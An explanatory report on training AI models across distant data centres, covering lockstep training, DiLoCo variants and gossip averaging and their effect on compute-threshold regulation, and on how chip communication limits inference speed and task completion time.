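Patel and colleagues point out that in lockstep training, a single chip that runs 10 per cent slower slows the whole run by 10 per cent. Hardware failures interrupted the training of Gemini 2.5 several times an hour. Google's software removed the affected chips and continued with the rest at about 97 per cent of full speed. This took tens of seconds per failure, whereas waiting for replacements would have taken ten minutes or more. The chips still spent 6.6 per cent of the run not computing, which is more than Epoch AI's design would lose to its exchanges.

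NVIDIA has tested lockstep training over a much longer distance, about 1,000 kilometres. It trained a model with 340 billion weights on 3,072 chips, half in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia. The company reports that this setup achieved over 96 per cent of the throughput it measured with all the chips in Chicago. Much of the data exchange took place while the chips were computing.

The round trip took 21 milliseconds, about twice the minimum for light in 1,000 kilometres of fibre. Cables rarely run in a straight line, and equipment adds delay. If latency in Epoch AI's ring were also twice as long as calculated, the exchange would still take only 240 milliseconds, or 5 per cent of a step.

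These figures come from NVIDIA, which sells the chips and publishes the software used in the test. Its account omits the link's bandwidth and the batch size, so nobody can use the result to check Epoch AI's formula. The test is good evidence that a distance of 1,000 kilometres need not slow training much. But it used less than a thousandth as many chips as Epoch AI's design, so it is weak evidence that millions of chips could work together over that distance.

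WhiteFiber (2026), an AI computing provider, reports a link of 111 terabits per second between two data centres 83 kilometres apart, with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. If the full bandwidth were available in each direction, sending the gradient would take about 0.14 seconds for a trillion-weight model but over 10 seconds for Epoch AI's model.

WhiteFiber describes the result as a research test before a commercial launch, while DriveNets (2026), which supplied the network, announced it as the first commercial deployment of its kind. Haim, who works in marketing at DriveNets, later gave a bandwidth of 136 terabits per second in *Inside WhiteFiber’s long-distance scale-across deployment* and added that training across both sites was nearly as fast as training at one. The comparison described in DriveNets' announcement used only one rack at each site, which is a much easier test than having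 thousands of chips share the link.

Microsoft and Google make larger claims but give less evidence. Microsoft has added 120,000 miles of fibre for a dedicated network between its AI sites, including those in Wisconsin and Atlanta. It says sites in different states can train a model together and finish in weeks instead of months, but it gives no throughput for a run across the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites. In the same announcement, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of its cloud business, said developers "really need" to be able to train across several regions, and that nobody else had yet reached the scale where this was a problem.

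Google Cloud advertises that its Virgo network can connect more than a million of the company's AI chips at several sites into one training cluster. Siman-Tov and Singh describe a more limited role for Virgo. They say it links up to 134,000 chips in a single network, while Jupiter, an older Google network that also links the chips to storage, connects sites for very large training runs. Neither account reports a training run that used a million chips.

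### One campus or many?

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large campus as long as they can get enough power there. Every long link adds a possible point of failure, and engineers have to coordinate schedules and backups across sites. Each site also needs its own permits and skilled workers, and a fibre route through several states needs further permits.

A single campus is also the safer choice if training methods change. Any method that works across distant sites will work on one campus, but a future method that needs much more communication might work only on a campus. Epoch AI therefore predicted single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and networks of distant sites for clusters of more than 10 gigawatts.

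Meta's construction fits this prediction. The many buildings of its Prometheus cluster are all in one business park in New Albany. Using satellite images and other records, Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment there could draw 471 megawatts in August 2026 and 1,022 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. Meta is using weatherproof tents and rented space in the park as well as ordinary data centres. Another Meta cluster has 83,000 chips in five buildings of 30 megawatts each, according to *Meta's GB200 cluster* (Lockwood, 2026).

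Microsoft connected distant sites earlier than Epoch AI's prediction would suggest. However, it also uses the network to assign separate jobs, such as fine-tuning or producing training text, to whichever site has free chips, so the connection would be useful even if no model ever trained in lockstep across it. For smaller companies such as WhiteFiber, the power limit at one site can be far below a gigawatt, so they may have reason to link sites sooner.

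Li and colleagues expect Meta to spread training across regions because, they write, the next generation of models will require millions of chips, more than the grid can support in one place. These regions could be more than 200 kilometres apart, with latencies of up to several milliseconds.

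## How rarely can distant sites exchange results?

In lockstep training, sites must exchange results after every step. In *infrequent synchronisation*, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before merging its results with the others'. The idea dates from the 1990s, and Google DeepMind adapted it to language models in 2023 with DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication").

### Training alone, then merging

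At the start of a round of DiLoCo, every site has the same weights. Each site trains on its own text for H steps without contacting the others, then subtracts its starting weights from its current weights. The sites average these differences, and a second training rule, the *outer optimiser*, uses the average to update the shared weights. Every site loads the new weights and begins the next round.

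D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_M) / M

v_new = μ × v_old + D

w_new = w_old + η × (D + μ × v_new)

Here d₁ to d_M are the differences from the M sites, and D is their average. The outer optimiser also keeps a running total of past averages, v, which fades at a rate set by μ. The size of the update depends on η. With μ at 0 and η at 1, the rule would average the sites' weights, but Google's researchers found that the running total made the models much better.

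Suppose two sites train a model with two weights. In the first round, v starts at zero, μ is 0.5 and η is 1.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights at the start | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Site A after H steps | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Site B after H steps | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Average difference | +0.07 | −0.02 |
| Change from the outer optimiser | +0.105 | −0.03 |
| Shared weights for the next round | 0.605 | 0.17 |

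If the sites move the first weight by another +0.07 on average in the second round, the running total grows, which raises the change to about +0.12. The outer optimiser therefore takes larger steps when successive rounds push a weight in the same direction, and smaller steps when the direction keeps reversing.

Each site sends one list of differences per round of H steps instead of a gradient at every step, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. Latency also becomes almost irrelevant. A signal takes about 0.1 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth through fibre, which is 10 per cent of a one-second training step but only 0.4 per cent of a round of 24 steps.

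The limit on H comes from the learning itself, because the copies drift apart while they train alone. Researchers at Pluralis Research, a company that works on training over slow connections, analysed this drift. For plain DiLoCo, Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, give this limit on the average squared distance between two sites' weights:

distance² ≤ 2 × α² × σ² × H

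Here α is each site's learning rate and σ² measures how noisy its gradients are. The squared distance can grow in proportion to H, so the distance can grow with the square root of H. If the sites trained alone for 500 steps instead of 24, they would send about 1/21 as much data but could drift only about 4.6 times as far apart.

That makes long rounds look attractive, but the derivation assumes a simpler optimiser than real training uses. In the experiments by Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, the distance between copies was also a poor guide to how well the different versions of the method learned. The safe length of a round therefore has to be found by experiment.

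### Sending the model in pieces

Plain DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but sends it all at the end of each round. A site training a trillion-weight model then has to send 16 terabits. Over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, this takes 160 seconds, during which the chips are idle.

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times. With 24 fragments and rounds of 24 steps, a site sends one fragment after every step but still sends each fragment only once every 24 steps. The site also keeps training during the exchange, so the merged fragment is slightly out of date when it arrives a few steps later. This does little harm if the delay is short.

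The bandwidth that a site needs to send its fragments in time is roughly:

B = N × b / (P × τ × s)

If a model has N weights of b bits each, split into P equal fragments, and each exchange of a fragment has τ steps of s seconds to finish, the required bandwidth is Nb/(Pτs) bits per second. For 5 billion weights at 16 bits, 24 fragments, two steps per exchange and one-second steps, this is about 1.7 gigabits per second.

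Google's simulations support this. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) calculate how much bandwidth would keep the chips busy 95 per cent of the time. For two data centres training a 5-billion-weight model with one-second steps, lockstep training would need 113 gigabits per second and their method 1.9. Reducing each exchanged number from 16 bits to 4 would lower that to 0.49. With eight data centres in a ring, each has to send 1.75 times as much as it would with two, so lockstep training would need about 198 gigabits per second and the compressed version less than 1.

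Too much compression harms the model. With 4 bits per number, the error of a small test model rose by only 0.09 per cent, though its average score on image tasks fell from 36.6 to 34.4. With 2 bits, the error rose by 32 per cent and the model could hardly describe a picture.

Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt network needs links of 6 petabits per second to train 72 trillion weights in lockstep. By the same formula, about 5 terabits per second would be enough with 24 fragments and the same 4.8-second steps. The MAREA transatlantic cable has 40 times that capacity. If smaller batches shortened the steps to 0.27 seconds, the sites would need about 90 terabits per second, which MAREA could still carry. However, nobody has shown that a model of that size would learn well if its sites synchronised infrequently.

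### Not waiting for the slowest site

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all sites to keep to the same schedule. If one breaks down or falls behind, the others have to wait for its fragment. Google published Decoupled DiLoCo in April 2026 to remove this wait.

The method divides the chips into groups called *learners*, each of which trains a complete copy of the model on its own share of the text. A learner can be a distant site or part of a building. During normal training, the learners communicate with a central synchroniser instead of exchanging weights with one another. This program keeps the shared weights and applies the outer optimiser. It needs so little computing that it can run on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips.

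After each step, a learner reports how many steps and tokens it has completed. When a fragment's turn comes, the synchroniser collects it from the learners that have reported, merges the versions and sends the result to all learners. It needs only one report to go ahead, but if there is time to spare, it waits briefly so that more learners can contribute. In most of Google's experiments, this wait was at most one step. A learner that misses a turn joins in again later.

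The synchroniser gives more weight to learners that have done more work:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

A learner that has read 20 million tokens in 20 steps gets a weight of 20. One that takes steps at half that speed reads 10 million tokens in 10 steps and gets a weight of 10. One that has lost half its chips but still takes steps at full speed reads 10 million tokens in 20 steps and gets a weight of 5, because its smaller batches give noisier gradients.

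The short wait is needed to preserve the model's quality. Douillard and colleagues ran eight learners on two types of Google chip with different speeds. When the synchroniser waited for all eight, the chips spent 84 per cent of the time on useful work. When it never waited, they reached 100 per cent, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because most merges included only one learner. With the short wait, the chips still reached 100 per cent and the score was 37.0.

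The main experiment concerns chip failures. If each chip failed once a year, a machine with 1.2 million chips would have a failure every 26 seconds. In ordinary lockstep training, each failure stops the whole run. Elastic lockstep training, the method Google used for Gemini 2.5, continues without the broken chips, but the whole run still stops while the software reorganises the remaining ones. With separate learners, only the affected learner has to stop.

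| | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockstep, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Lockstep, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

The percentages are the share of machine time spent on useful training steps. At 1.2 million chips, raising that share from 58 to 88 per cent would shorten a 100-day run to 66 days. Eight learners of 150,000 chips each spend as large a share of their time on useful steps as a single lockstep machine of 150,000 chips, so dividing a machine into separate learners avoids most of the useful time lost by making it larger.

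All these failures were simulated. Google used only thousands of real chips, drew up a random schedule of breakdowns for a hypothetical machine, and shrank the training batches to match. The researchers say they chose the number of chips and the failure rate arbitrarily. The simulation is good evidence that independent learners lose less time, but the exact percentages depend on how often real chips fail and how long they take to repair.

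In a separate test over real distances, Douillard and colleagues placed eight learners in four regions of the United States and trained a 12-billion-weight model with no more than the minimum bandwidth available. The training steps took about as long as with all the learners in one data centre. Lockstep training over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower. They call the comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning to train in lockstep across the country would reserve more bandwidth first. They report only the speed of this run, so the test doesn't show whether the model learned as well.

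Independent learners also make it easier to use spare capacity. In another experiment, four learners trained all the time and up to twelve more joined for part of the run, as they might when electricity is cheap at night. With all twelve, training took 62 per cent of the usual time, compared with 80 per cent for lockstep training with the same extra chips. When the extra capacity only doubled the number of learners, lockstep training gained nothing, because moving the model to the new machines took time and each step was slowed by exchanging gradients between sites over connections with no reserved bandwidth. Independent learners could suit power plants like those in Epoch AI's study, which have spare electricity for most of the year but not all of it.

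### Does the model get worse?

Google found little difference in quality between training with eight learners and training in lockstep. A 5-billion-weight model trained on a trillion tokens under the simulated failures of 1.2 million chips averaged 69.8 on text tasks, compared with 69.7 for elastic lockstep training. On image tasks it scored 58.6, compared with 59.4. Results were also comparable for mixture-of-experts models and for ordinary models of up to 9 billion weights.

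Small differences between individual models are hard to interpret. After further training to make the 5-billion-weight models more useful, the lockstep model solved 23.8 per cent of a set of school maths problems, a Decoupled DiLoCo model solved 35.4 per cent, and another, trained with simulated failures, solved 28.7 per cent. But the lockstep model was ahead by about 3 points on a test of expert knowledge. Such scores probably vary a lot from one training run to the next, since infrequent synchronisation is unlikely to improve a model's arithmetic while damaging its knowledge. A real loss of a point or two could therefore go unnoticed.

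More learners could be a greater problem. The next table gives average scores for a 2-billion-weight model trained on 26 billion tokens, without failures.

| | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lockstep | 55.1 | 38.2 |
| 2 learners | 55.1 | 36.8 |
| 4 learners | 55.9 | 36.8 |
| 8 learners | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 16 learners | 54.5 | 33.6 |

The text scores hardly change, but with 16 learners the image score is 4 points lower than with 8. Some of this drop is probably noise, because another model with 16 learners scored higher, at 35.1, even though simulated failures disrupted its training. Still, both image scores with 16 learners are below those with fewer learners.

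One cause is that learners working alone change the weights in almost unrelated directions. If one learner moves two weights by (1, 0) and another moves them by (0, 1), each change has a length of 1, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has a length of about 0.71. With 16 unrelated changes of equal length, the average is about a quarter as long as each change. The outer optimiser then takes steps that are too small unless engineers adjust it for the number of learners.

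Douillard and colleagues correct this by averaging the lengths and the directions separately. In the example, the merged change becomes (0.71, 0.71), which has a length of 1 again. With 16 learners, the correction raised the image score from 28.2 to 33.6 and the text score from 52.7 to 54.5. The correction restores the length of the step but cannot bring the learners' directions closer together.

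Longer training helps too. With eight learners, the 2-billion-weight model was slightly behind lockstep training after 26 billion tokens, but after 1.3 trillion tokens it was slightly ahead, scoring 64.9 against 64.5 on text and 52.1 against 50.6 on images. The researchers conclude that their method compares better with lockstep training as models get larger and training runs get longer. They expect the same with 16 learners, but don't report a long run with that many.

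Acker and colleagues had less success with another version of DiLoCo in 2025. Douillard and colleagues at Google report that it produced a worse model than lockstep training did, and that further training did not close the gap. The Google researchers think this shows how much depends on getting the details right.

Current frontier models are also much larger than the ones whose quality Google tested. A trillion-weight model has over 100 times as many weights as the largest of those. The trend towards better results at larger sizes is encouraging, but a company would need more evidence before spending months of a large cluster's time on one model. It might first use the method for a smaller model, or divide a large machine into two or four learners, which carries less risk to quality and still gives a substantial gain in simulations.

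### Training over the internet

Sites that can exchange results this rarely may not need private fibre. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model, on machines in several countries. In Covenant-72B (2026), Lidin and colleagues trained a 72-billion-weight model over the internet, using a process designed for participants who do not have to trust one another.

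More people can join such runs than can use a Google cluster, but most home computers could not take part. In DiLoCo, every participant needs a complete copy of the model. At 16 bits each, 72 billion weights take up 144 gigabytes, and the records that the training program keeps for each weight roughly triple the total. Over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, a new participant would need almost an hour to download everything, and nearly 20 minutes to send a full set of differences at the end of a round.

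Unreliable connections are another obstacle. When the sites add up their differences in a ring, the slowest link determines how long the exchange takes, and one broken link can force them to start again. A central synchroniser like Google's avoids this, but somebody has to run it and give it enough bandwidth for all the participants.

Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues use *gossip* instead, in which sites pair up at random and average their results. Suppose four sites have the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 for one weight, so the overall average is 4. If the first site pairs with the third and the second with the fourth, their values become 3, 5, 3 and 5. The squared distances from the average add up to 20 before the exchange and 4 after it. The other two pairings give 16 and 0, so on average one exchange reduces the sum to a third. With many sites, it falls to about half. If a connection fails, only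 that pair misses its turn.

The researchers combine gossip with averaging in the background. While the sites train for one round, they also average everyone's weights from the previous round. At the end of the round, each site adds its own latest change to that average. It can first average its change with one partner's, which keeps the copies closer together but makes both sites wait. If the sites skip this step, none of them has to stop for an exchange, but the theoretical limit on the squared distance between copies is twice that of plain DiLoCo.

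In tests with slow connections, gossip kept the chips busy much more of the time than plain DiLoCo did. The models learned at a comparable rate, and in some versions almost as well as with DiLoCo. But the largest model had only about 1.5 billion weights, so gossip is even further than Decoupled DiLoCo from being able to train a frontier model.

### What happens to rules that rely on large sites?

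Some AI laws use the amount of computation in training to decide which models need closer oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Such a rule is easier to enforce when training happens at a large site, because the site needs permits and a grid connection and shows up in satellite images, as Meta's cluster in New Albany does.

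Spreading a run over many sites does not take it below the reporting threshold, because the law counts all the operations that went into a model, wherever they took place. The developer has to report the run either way, but spreading it out changes how easily the authorities could discover it if the developer tried to hide it.

This will probably become harder, because each site can be smaller and the sites can use ordinary commercial connections instead of thousands of kilometres of new fibre. They can also combine different types of chip, and join or leave during the run. If the sites are in different countries, each authority may see only a fraction of the computation. If the participants in a run over the internet each own their machines, it may be unclear who counts as the developer.

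For the largest models, though, the sites would still be easy to notice. At NVIDIA's estimate of 2.5 kilowatts per chip, 1.2 million chips need 3 gigawatts. Eight sites would each need 375 megawatts, about the capacity of one power plant in Epoch AI's design. Keeping each site to 10 megawatts would take 300 sites. Google's experiments went no further than 16 learners, and quality was already starting to decline at that number.

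However, inspectors who look for large buildings would probably miss a run close to the legal threshold whether or not the developer divided it up. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would contribute about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so 2,900 such chips could reach 10²⁵. Even at 2.5 kilowatts each, they would need only about 7 megawatts, or less than 1 megawatt at each of eight sites. A single 7-megawatt site would not stand out among ordinary data centres either.

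Spreading training across sites also creates new ways for others to discover it. Every DiLoCo site has a complete copy of the model, so an employee at any of them could steal it or report it to the authorities. The developer still needs at least as many chips as it would at a single site, so governments could monitor chip sales or require cloud companies to report customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Older chips that have already changed hands would be harder to trace, and Decoupled DiLoCo makes them more useful by letting them train alongside new ones.

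Dispersed training therefore weakens the case for relying on satellite images and site inspections more than the case for computation thresholds. Rules that place duties on developers and track chips would lose much less of their force. The largest runs would become difficult to detect only if hundreds of small sites could train one model without a serious loss of quality, so experiments with more learners matter to regulators as well as engineers.

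## How fast does a model in the cloud think?

A model answering a question writes one token at a time, and its chips have to exchange results many times for every token. These exchanges limit how fast the model can write and how far apart its chips can be. Distant sites can still train a model together, because during training each site can compute for seconds or even minutes before it needs results from the others.

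### One token at a time

Suppose a surgeon asks a model which antibiotic to give before an operation. The software picks the first token of the answer from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model can't calculate the tenth token before the ninth, because the ninth is part of its input.

A model reads much faster than it writes, because the whole prompt is available from the start and the chips can process its tokens at the same time. With its reasoning switched off, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model from China, takes 1.7 seconds to start answering, according to Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. The test prompts are 10,000 tokens long, so the model reads at least 5,900 tokens per second, compared with about 5 for a person who reads 230 words a minute.

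The model keeps the intermediate values it has calculated for earlier text in an *attention cache*, so it doesn't have to process that text again. But the chip still has to fetch the weights from its main memory for every token, because they don't fit in the small memory close to its calculating units. In a model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, each layer takes up 1.75 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, while NVIDIA's older H100 chip can hold only about 50 megabytes in that closer memory.

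### The shortest possible time per token

Two delays set a lower limit on the time per token:

T = W / (n × B) + L × E × t

The first is the time it takes to read the weights, where W is the number of bytes to read, n is the number of chips, and B is each chip's memory bandwidth in bytes per second. The second is the time the chips spend exchanging results, with L layers, E exchanges per layer and t seconds per exchange.

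Adding chips shortens the first delay, because each chip has fewer weights to read, but it lengthens the second, because each exchange involves more chips. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts the time per exchange at roughly 2 microseconds × (√n − 1) and assumes four exchanges per layer. For Meta's open model Llama 3 70B on H100 chips, this gives:

| Chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
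|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.2 ms | 1.2 ms | about 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
| 104 | 0.4 ms | 5.9 ms | about 160 |

The model is fastest on 26 chips, and a company that spent four times as much on hardware would get slower answers. At that number, exchanging results between chips takes longer than reading weights. For large models, Erdil's formula implies that making memory eight times as fast would only halve the time per token, while making the exchanges eight times as fast would cut it to a quarter.

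Larger models are slower even with the best number of chips. Erdil finds that the time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights. Of the three versions of PaLM that Google tested, the largest had nearly 70 times as many weights as the smallest and took 8 times as long per token. By Wen and Chklovskii's formula, the delay across a brain also grows with the square root of its number of neurons, though for different reasons.

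*LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast models could write on future hardware, also finds that the delay of each exchange matters more as memory gets faster, and becomes one of the main limits once memory is about ten times as fast as the H100's. Rubin's memory is already almost six times as fast. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) warns that *LIMINAL* predicts speeds far beyond those at which anyone has checked its method, and that its assumptions about fast exchanges may be too optimistic.

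Real systems are slower than the formula allows. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) compares measured speeds with the time needed to read the weights and the attention cache, for models with 7 to 8 billion weights serving a single user. An H100 reached only 19 to 31 per cent of the speed its memory would allow. The L4, a cheaper chip with much slower memory, reached 35 to 81 per cent. Faster memory shortens only the reading time, so the other delays take up a larger share of the total.

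### Faster replies or more of them

A company rarely runs a model for one user at a time. A chip can use each weight it fetches for many users' tokens before fetching the next. Each token needs only two arithmetic operations per weight, and an H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second. It can do the arithmetic for about 300 users in the time it takes to read the weights once.

The saving is smaller at first for a mixture-of-experts model, because different users' tokens need different experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. If each token picked its weights at random, b users together would need this share of them:

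1 − (1 − 49 / 1,600)^b

Suppose the model runs on eight Rubin chips at one byte per weight. Together, the chips can read 154 terabytes per second, so reading a single user's 49 gigabytes takes 0.32 milliseconds. With 80 layers, two exchanges per layer and 5 microseconds per exchange, communication adds 0.8 milliseconds.

| Users at once | Weights read | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second |
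|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.1 ms | 890 | 890 |
| 10 | 27% | 3.6 ms | 280 | 2,800 |
| 100 | 96% | 10.7 ms | 93 | 9,300 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 11.2 ms | 89 | 89,000 |

Going from one user to a thousand makes each reply ten times slower but raises total output a hundredfold. Most of the slowdown comes with the first hundred users, because after that the chips are already reading nearly all the weights.

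Artificial Analysis measured 81 tokens per second for this model, close to the figures in the last two rows. The match is partly luck, because the number of layers, the exchange time and the chips in the example are all assumptions. Even so, it suggests why customers get only about a tenth of the 890 tokens per second that the model could write for one user.

The table leaves out the attention caches, which the chips also have to read for every token. Each user's cache is different, so a single read cannot serve many users, as it can with the weights. The eight chips have about 700 gigabytes of memory left after loading the model. If the caches of 1,000 users filled that space, reading them would add 4.6 milliseconds per token and reduce each user's speed from 89 to about 63 tokens per second. DeepSeek's models compress their caches heavily, which saves memory and reading time but, as Erdil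 points out, requires more arithmetic.

A 100-megawatt site has room for 5,000 such groups of eight chips. With 100 users per group, the site would generate about 46 million tokens per second, but no single reply would arrive faster than 93 tokens per second. A second site would double the total without making any reply faster.

Companies also sell speed. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2, its most powerful generally available model, writes up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). A company can provide such a mode by putting fewer users on the same chips. In the table, going from 100 users to 10 makes each reply three times as fast and each token about 3.3 times as expensive to produce.

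### Why one reply stays in one building

Splitting each layer between distant sites slows training, because the signal's travel time repeats at every layer. When a model writes, it repeats for every token as well. With 80 layers and two exchanges per layer, the chips exchange results 160 times per token. If 1,000 kilometres of fibre separated them, each exchange would take at least 5 milliseconds:

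80 × 2 × 5 ms = 0.8 s per token

A reply of 500 tokens would take almost seven minutes, about three times as long as reading it aloud.

Engineers could instead split the model only once. The first site would calculate layers 1 to 40 and send the results to the second, which would calculate layers 41 to 80, pick the token and send it back. Each token would need two trips, which add 10 milliseconds in total. The next table shows how many tokens per second one user would get if everything except the signal's travel time took 10 milliseconds per token.

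| Distance between chips | One-way delay | Every layer split | Model split once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 1 µs | 98 | 100 |
| 10 km | 50 µs | 56 | 99 |
| 1,000 km | 5 ms | 1.2 | 50 |

Splitting the model once between two sites needs little bandwidth. If the first site sends 16,000 numbers of 16 bits each per token, 10,000 tokens per second require about 2.6 gigabits per second, a small fraction of the capacity of one 800-gigabit port. Total output need not fall, because each site can work on other users' replies while it waits.

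Still, companies have little reason to split a model across sites when serving users. In training, splitting a model by layer can reduce the gradient data that sites exchange. Erdil points out that a model in use produces no gradients, so two sites with a complete copy each can serve different users without communicating. Splitting helps only if neither site has enough memory for the whole model, and six Rubin chips can store 1.6 trillion weights at one byte each.

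Some systems reduce the number of passes by guessing ahead. A small model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If five tokens were right each time, a model with every layer split over 1,000 kilometres could write about 6 tokens per second instead of 1.2. That is faster than speech, but guessing ahead would speed up a model in one building by the same factor.

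Users can be much further from the chips than the chips are from one another. A signal takes about 0.1 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth through fibre, but the tokens follow one another down the cable, so the user notices this delay only at the start of a reply. Distance slows an agent more when it controls a program on the user's computer, because it has to wait for a round trip every time it needs the result of an action.

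### How fast do current models write?

A narrator who speaks 160 words a minute produces about 3.5 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis measured these speeds in early November 2026:

| | Tokens per second | Compared with speech | Time for a 500-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 450 times | 0.9 s |
| Mercury 2.5 | 1,178 | 340 times | 4 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest effort | 94 | 27 times | 633 s |
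| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 89 | 25 times | 158 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, highest effort | 81 | 23 times | 32 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | 67 | 19 times | 356 s |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 30 | 9 times | 86 s |
| A person speaking | 3.5 | | about 140 s |

At 94 tokens per second, a model gets through all its layers in about 11 milliseconds. A neuron that fires 100 times a second would fire about once in that time.

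Speed depends on how a company runs a model as well as on the model itself. The open model K2 Horizon 375B generated 681 tokens per second when Artificial Analysis measured it at the end of October, but five days later it generated only 123. GPT-6 Astra slowed from 79 to 67 over the same period. Llama 3.3 70B ran at 89 tokens per second, well below the maximum of 234 that Erdil calculated for a model of the same size on H100 chips.

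Specialised chips can avoid much of the wait for memory. Groq's chips, for example, hold the weights in very fast memory on the chip itself, but this memory is small, so a large model has to be spread over many chips. The leaderboard does not list the hardware behind each model, so its highest speeds are not evidence for any particular chip. Some of those speeds come from Inception's Mercury models, which avoid a full pass through the model for each token by refining many tokens at once instead of producing them strictly in order.

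### Why tokens per second do not measure thinking

Claude Opus 5.5 writes 27 times as fast as a person speaks, but at its highest effort setting it takes over ten minutes to give a reply that a person could read aloud in under two and a half minutes. It spends nearly all of that time *reasoning*, which means writing text for its own use before it answers.

A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, however hard the question is. DeepSeek V4 Pro performs about 98 billion operations to write "the" and about as many to write the decisive digit of a calculation. To think longer about a problem, a model generally has to write more tokens, so its thinking time depends on both how many tokens it needs and how fast it writes them.

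Artificial Analysis tests models on tasks in areas such as coding, science and office work, and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. In these tests, GPT-6 Astra took 19.2 minutes per task at its highest effort setting and 9.4 minutes one setting lower. The model wrote at nearly the same speed at both settings, 45 and 47 tokens per second, and the extra time raised its score only from 55 to 57.

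A model that writes faster can still take longer to finish a task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 writes 139 tokens per second at its highest setting, compared with 94 for Opus 5.5. But in a later edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Sonnet took 31.4 minutes per task and Opus took 25.2. These figures imply that Sonnet wrote nearly twice as much text per task, yet it scored 55 to Opus's 59.

The most capable model in November was also one of the slowest to finish. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and took an average of 45 minutes per task. Fable wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median model. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL wrote 428 tokens per second but scored only 14.

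Speech is an equally poor measure of how fast people think. A surgeon who studies a scan for ten seconds and says "no" has spoken at six words a minute, but her brain was working the whole time. The figure of 3.5 tokens per second measures how fast people can say what they think. Nobody knows how many tokens a model would need to write to reach the surgeon's decision. A fairer comparison would time the person and the model from the question to a correct answer.

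### What slows down a whole task

Even the minutes per task leave something out. Artificial Analysis counts only the time a model spends writing, without the wait for the first token or other overhead. An agent also has to wait for its tools and often for people:

task time = tokens / writing speed + waiting for tools + waiting for people

Suppose an agent fixes a fault in a program. It writes 60,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second, which takes 10 minutes. It runs the program's tests 12 times at 5 minutes each, which takes an hour, and a programmer checks the result four hours later. The whole task takes 310 minutes. A model that wrote ten times as fast would finish in 301 minutes, a saving of 3 per cent. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job can save at most the time that part takes.

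Some work takes a long time however fast a model thinks. A model could design a new surgical stitch in minutes, but the surgeons testing it would still have to wait weeks for the wounds to heal.

Better software can shorten the waits for tools. OpenAI reports that in its own simulations of a computer-use test, GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes for a typical task, compared with about 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also rewrote parts of the program the model uses to control a computer, and says that the new model and program together finish tasks 1.9 times as fast in another test.

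The wait for people is harder to shorten. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double output within a year. He measured output in *pull requests*, proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before they are added. The company did not limit how much its developers could use the AI tools.

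By April 2026, developers were producing 44.3 pull requests a month instead of 21.2. AI had written about 90 per cent of them, according to the company's own labels. The changes were also larger, with a median of 61 lines instead of 35. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

AI may not account for all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer with co-workers in the same month, and their main estimate was a 46 per cent increase over earlier output. Two stricter methods, which compared AI users only with people who had not yet started using AI, gave increases of 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result was statistically clear. The researchers think these methods underestimate a benefit that grows with practice. Developers gained about 12 per cent when they first used AI, and the rest came over the following months.

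Even the highest of these figures is small compared with the speed of the models. A fast typist produces under 3 tokens per second, so a model producing 94 tokens per second writes more than 30 times as fast. If typing had been the main bottleneck, output should have risen far more than twofold.

Much of the extra work fell on reviewers. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but its human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each had to handle about twice as many. People reviewed 68 per cent of changes, down from 89 per cent, while AI reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. The share of changes with a written comment from a person therefore fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

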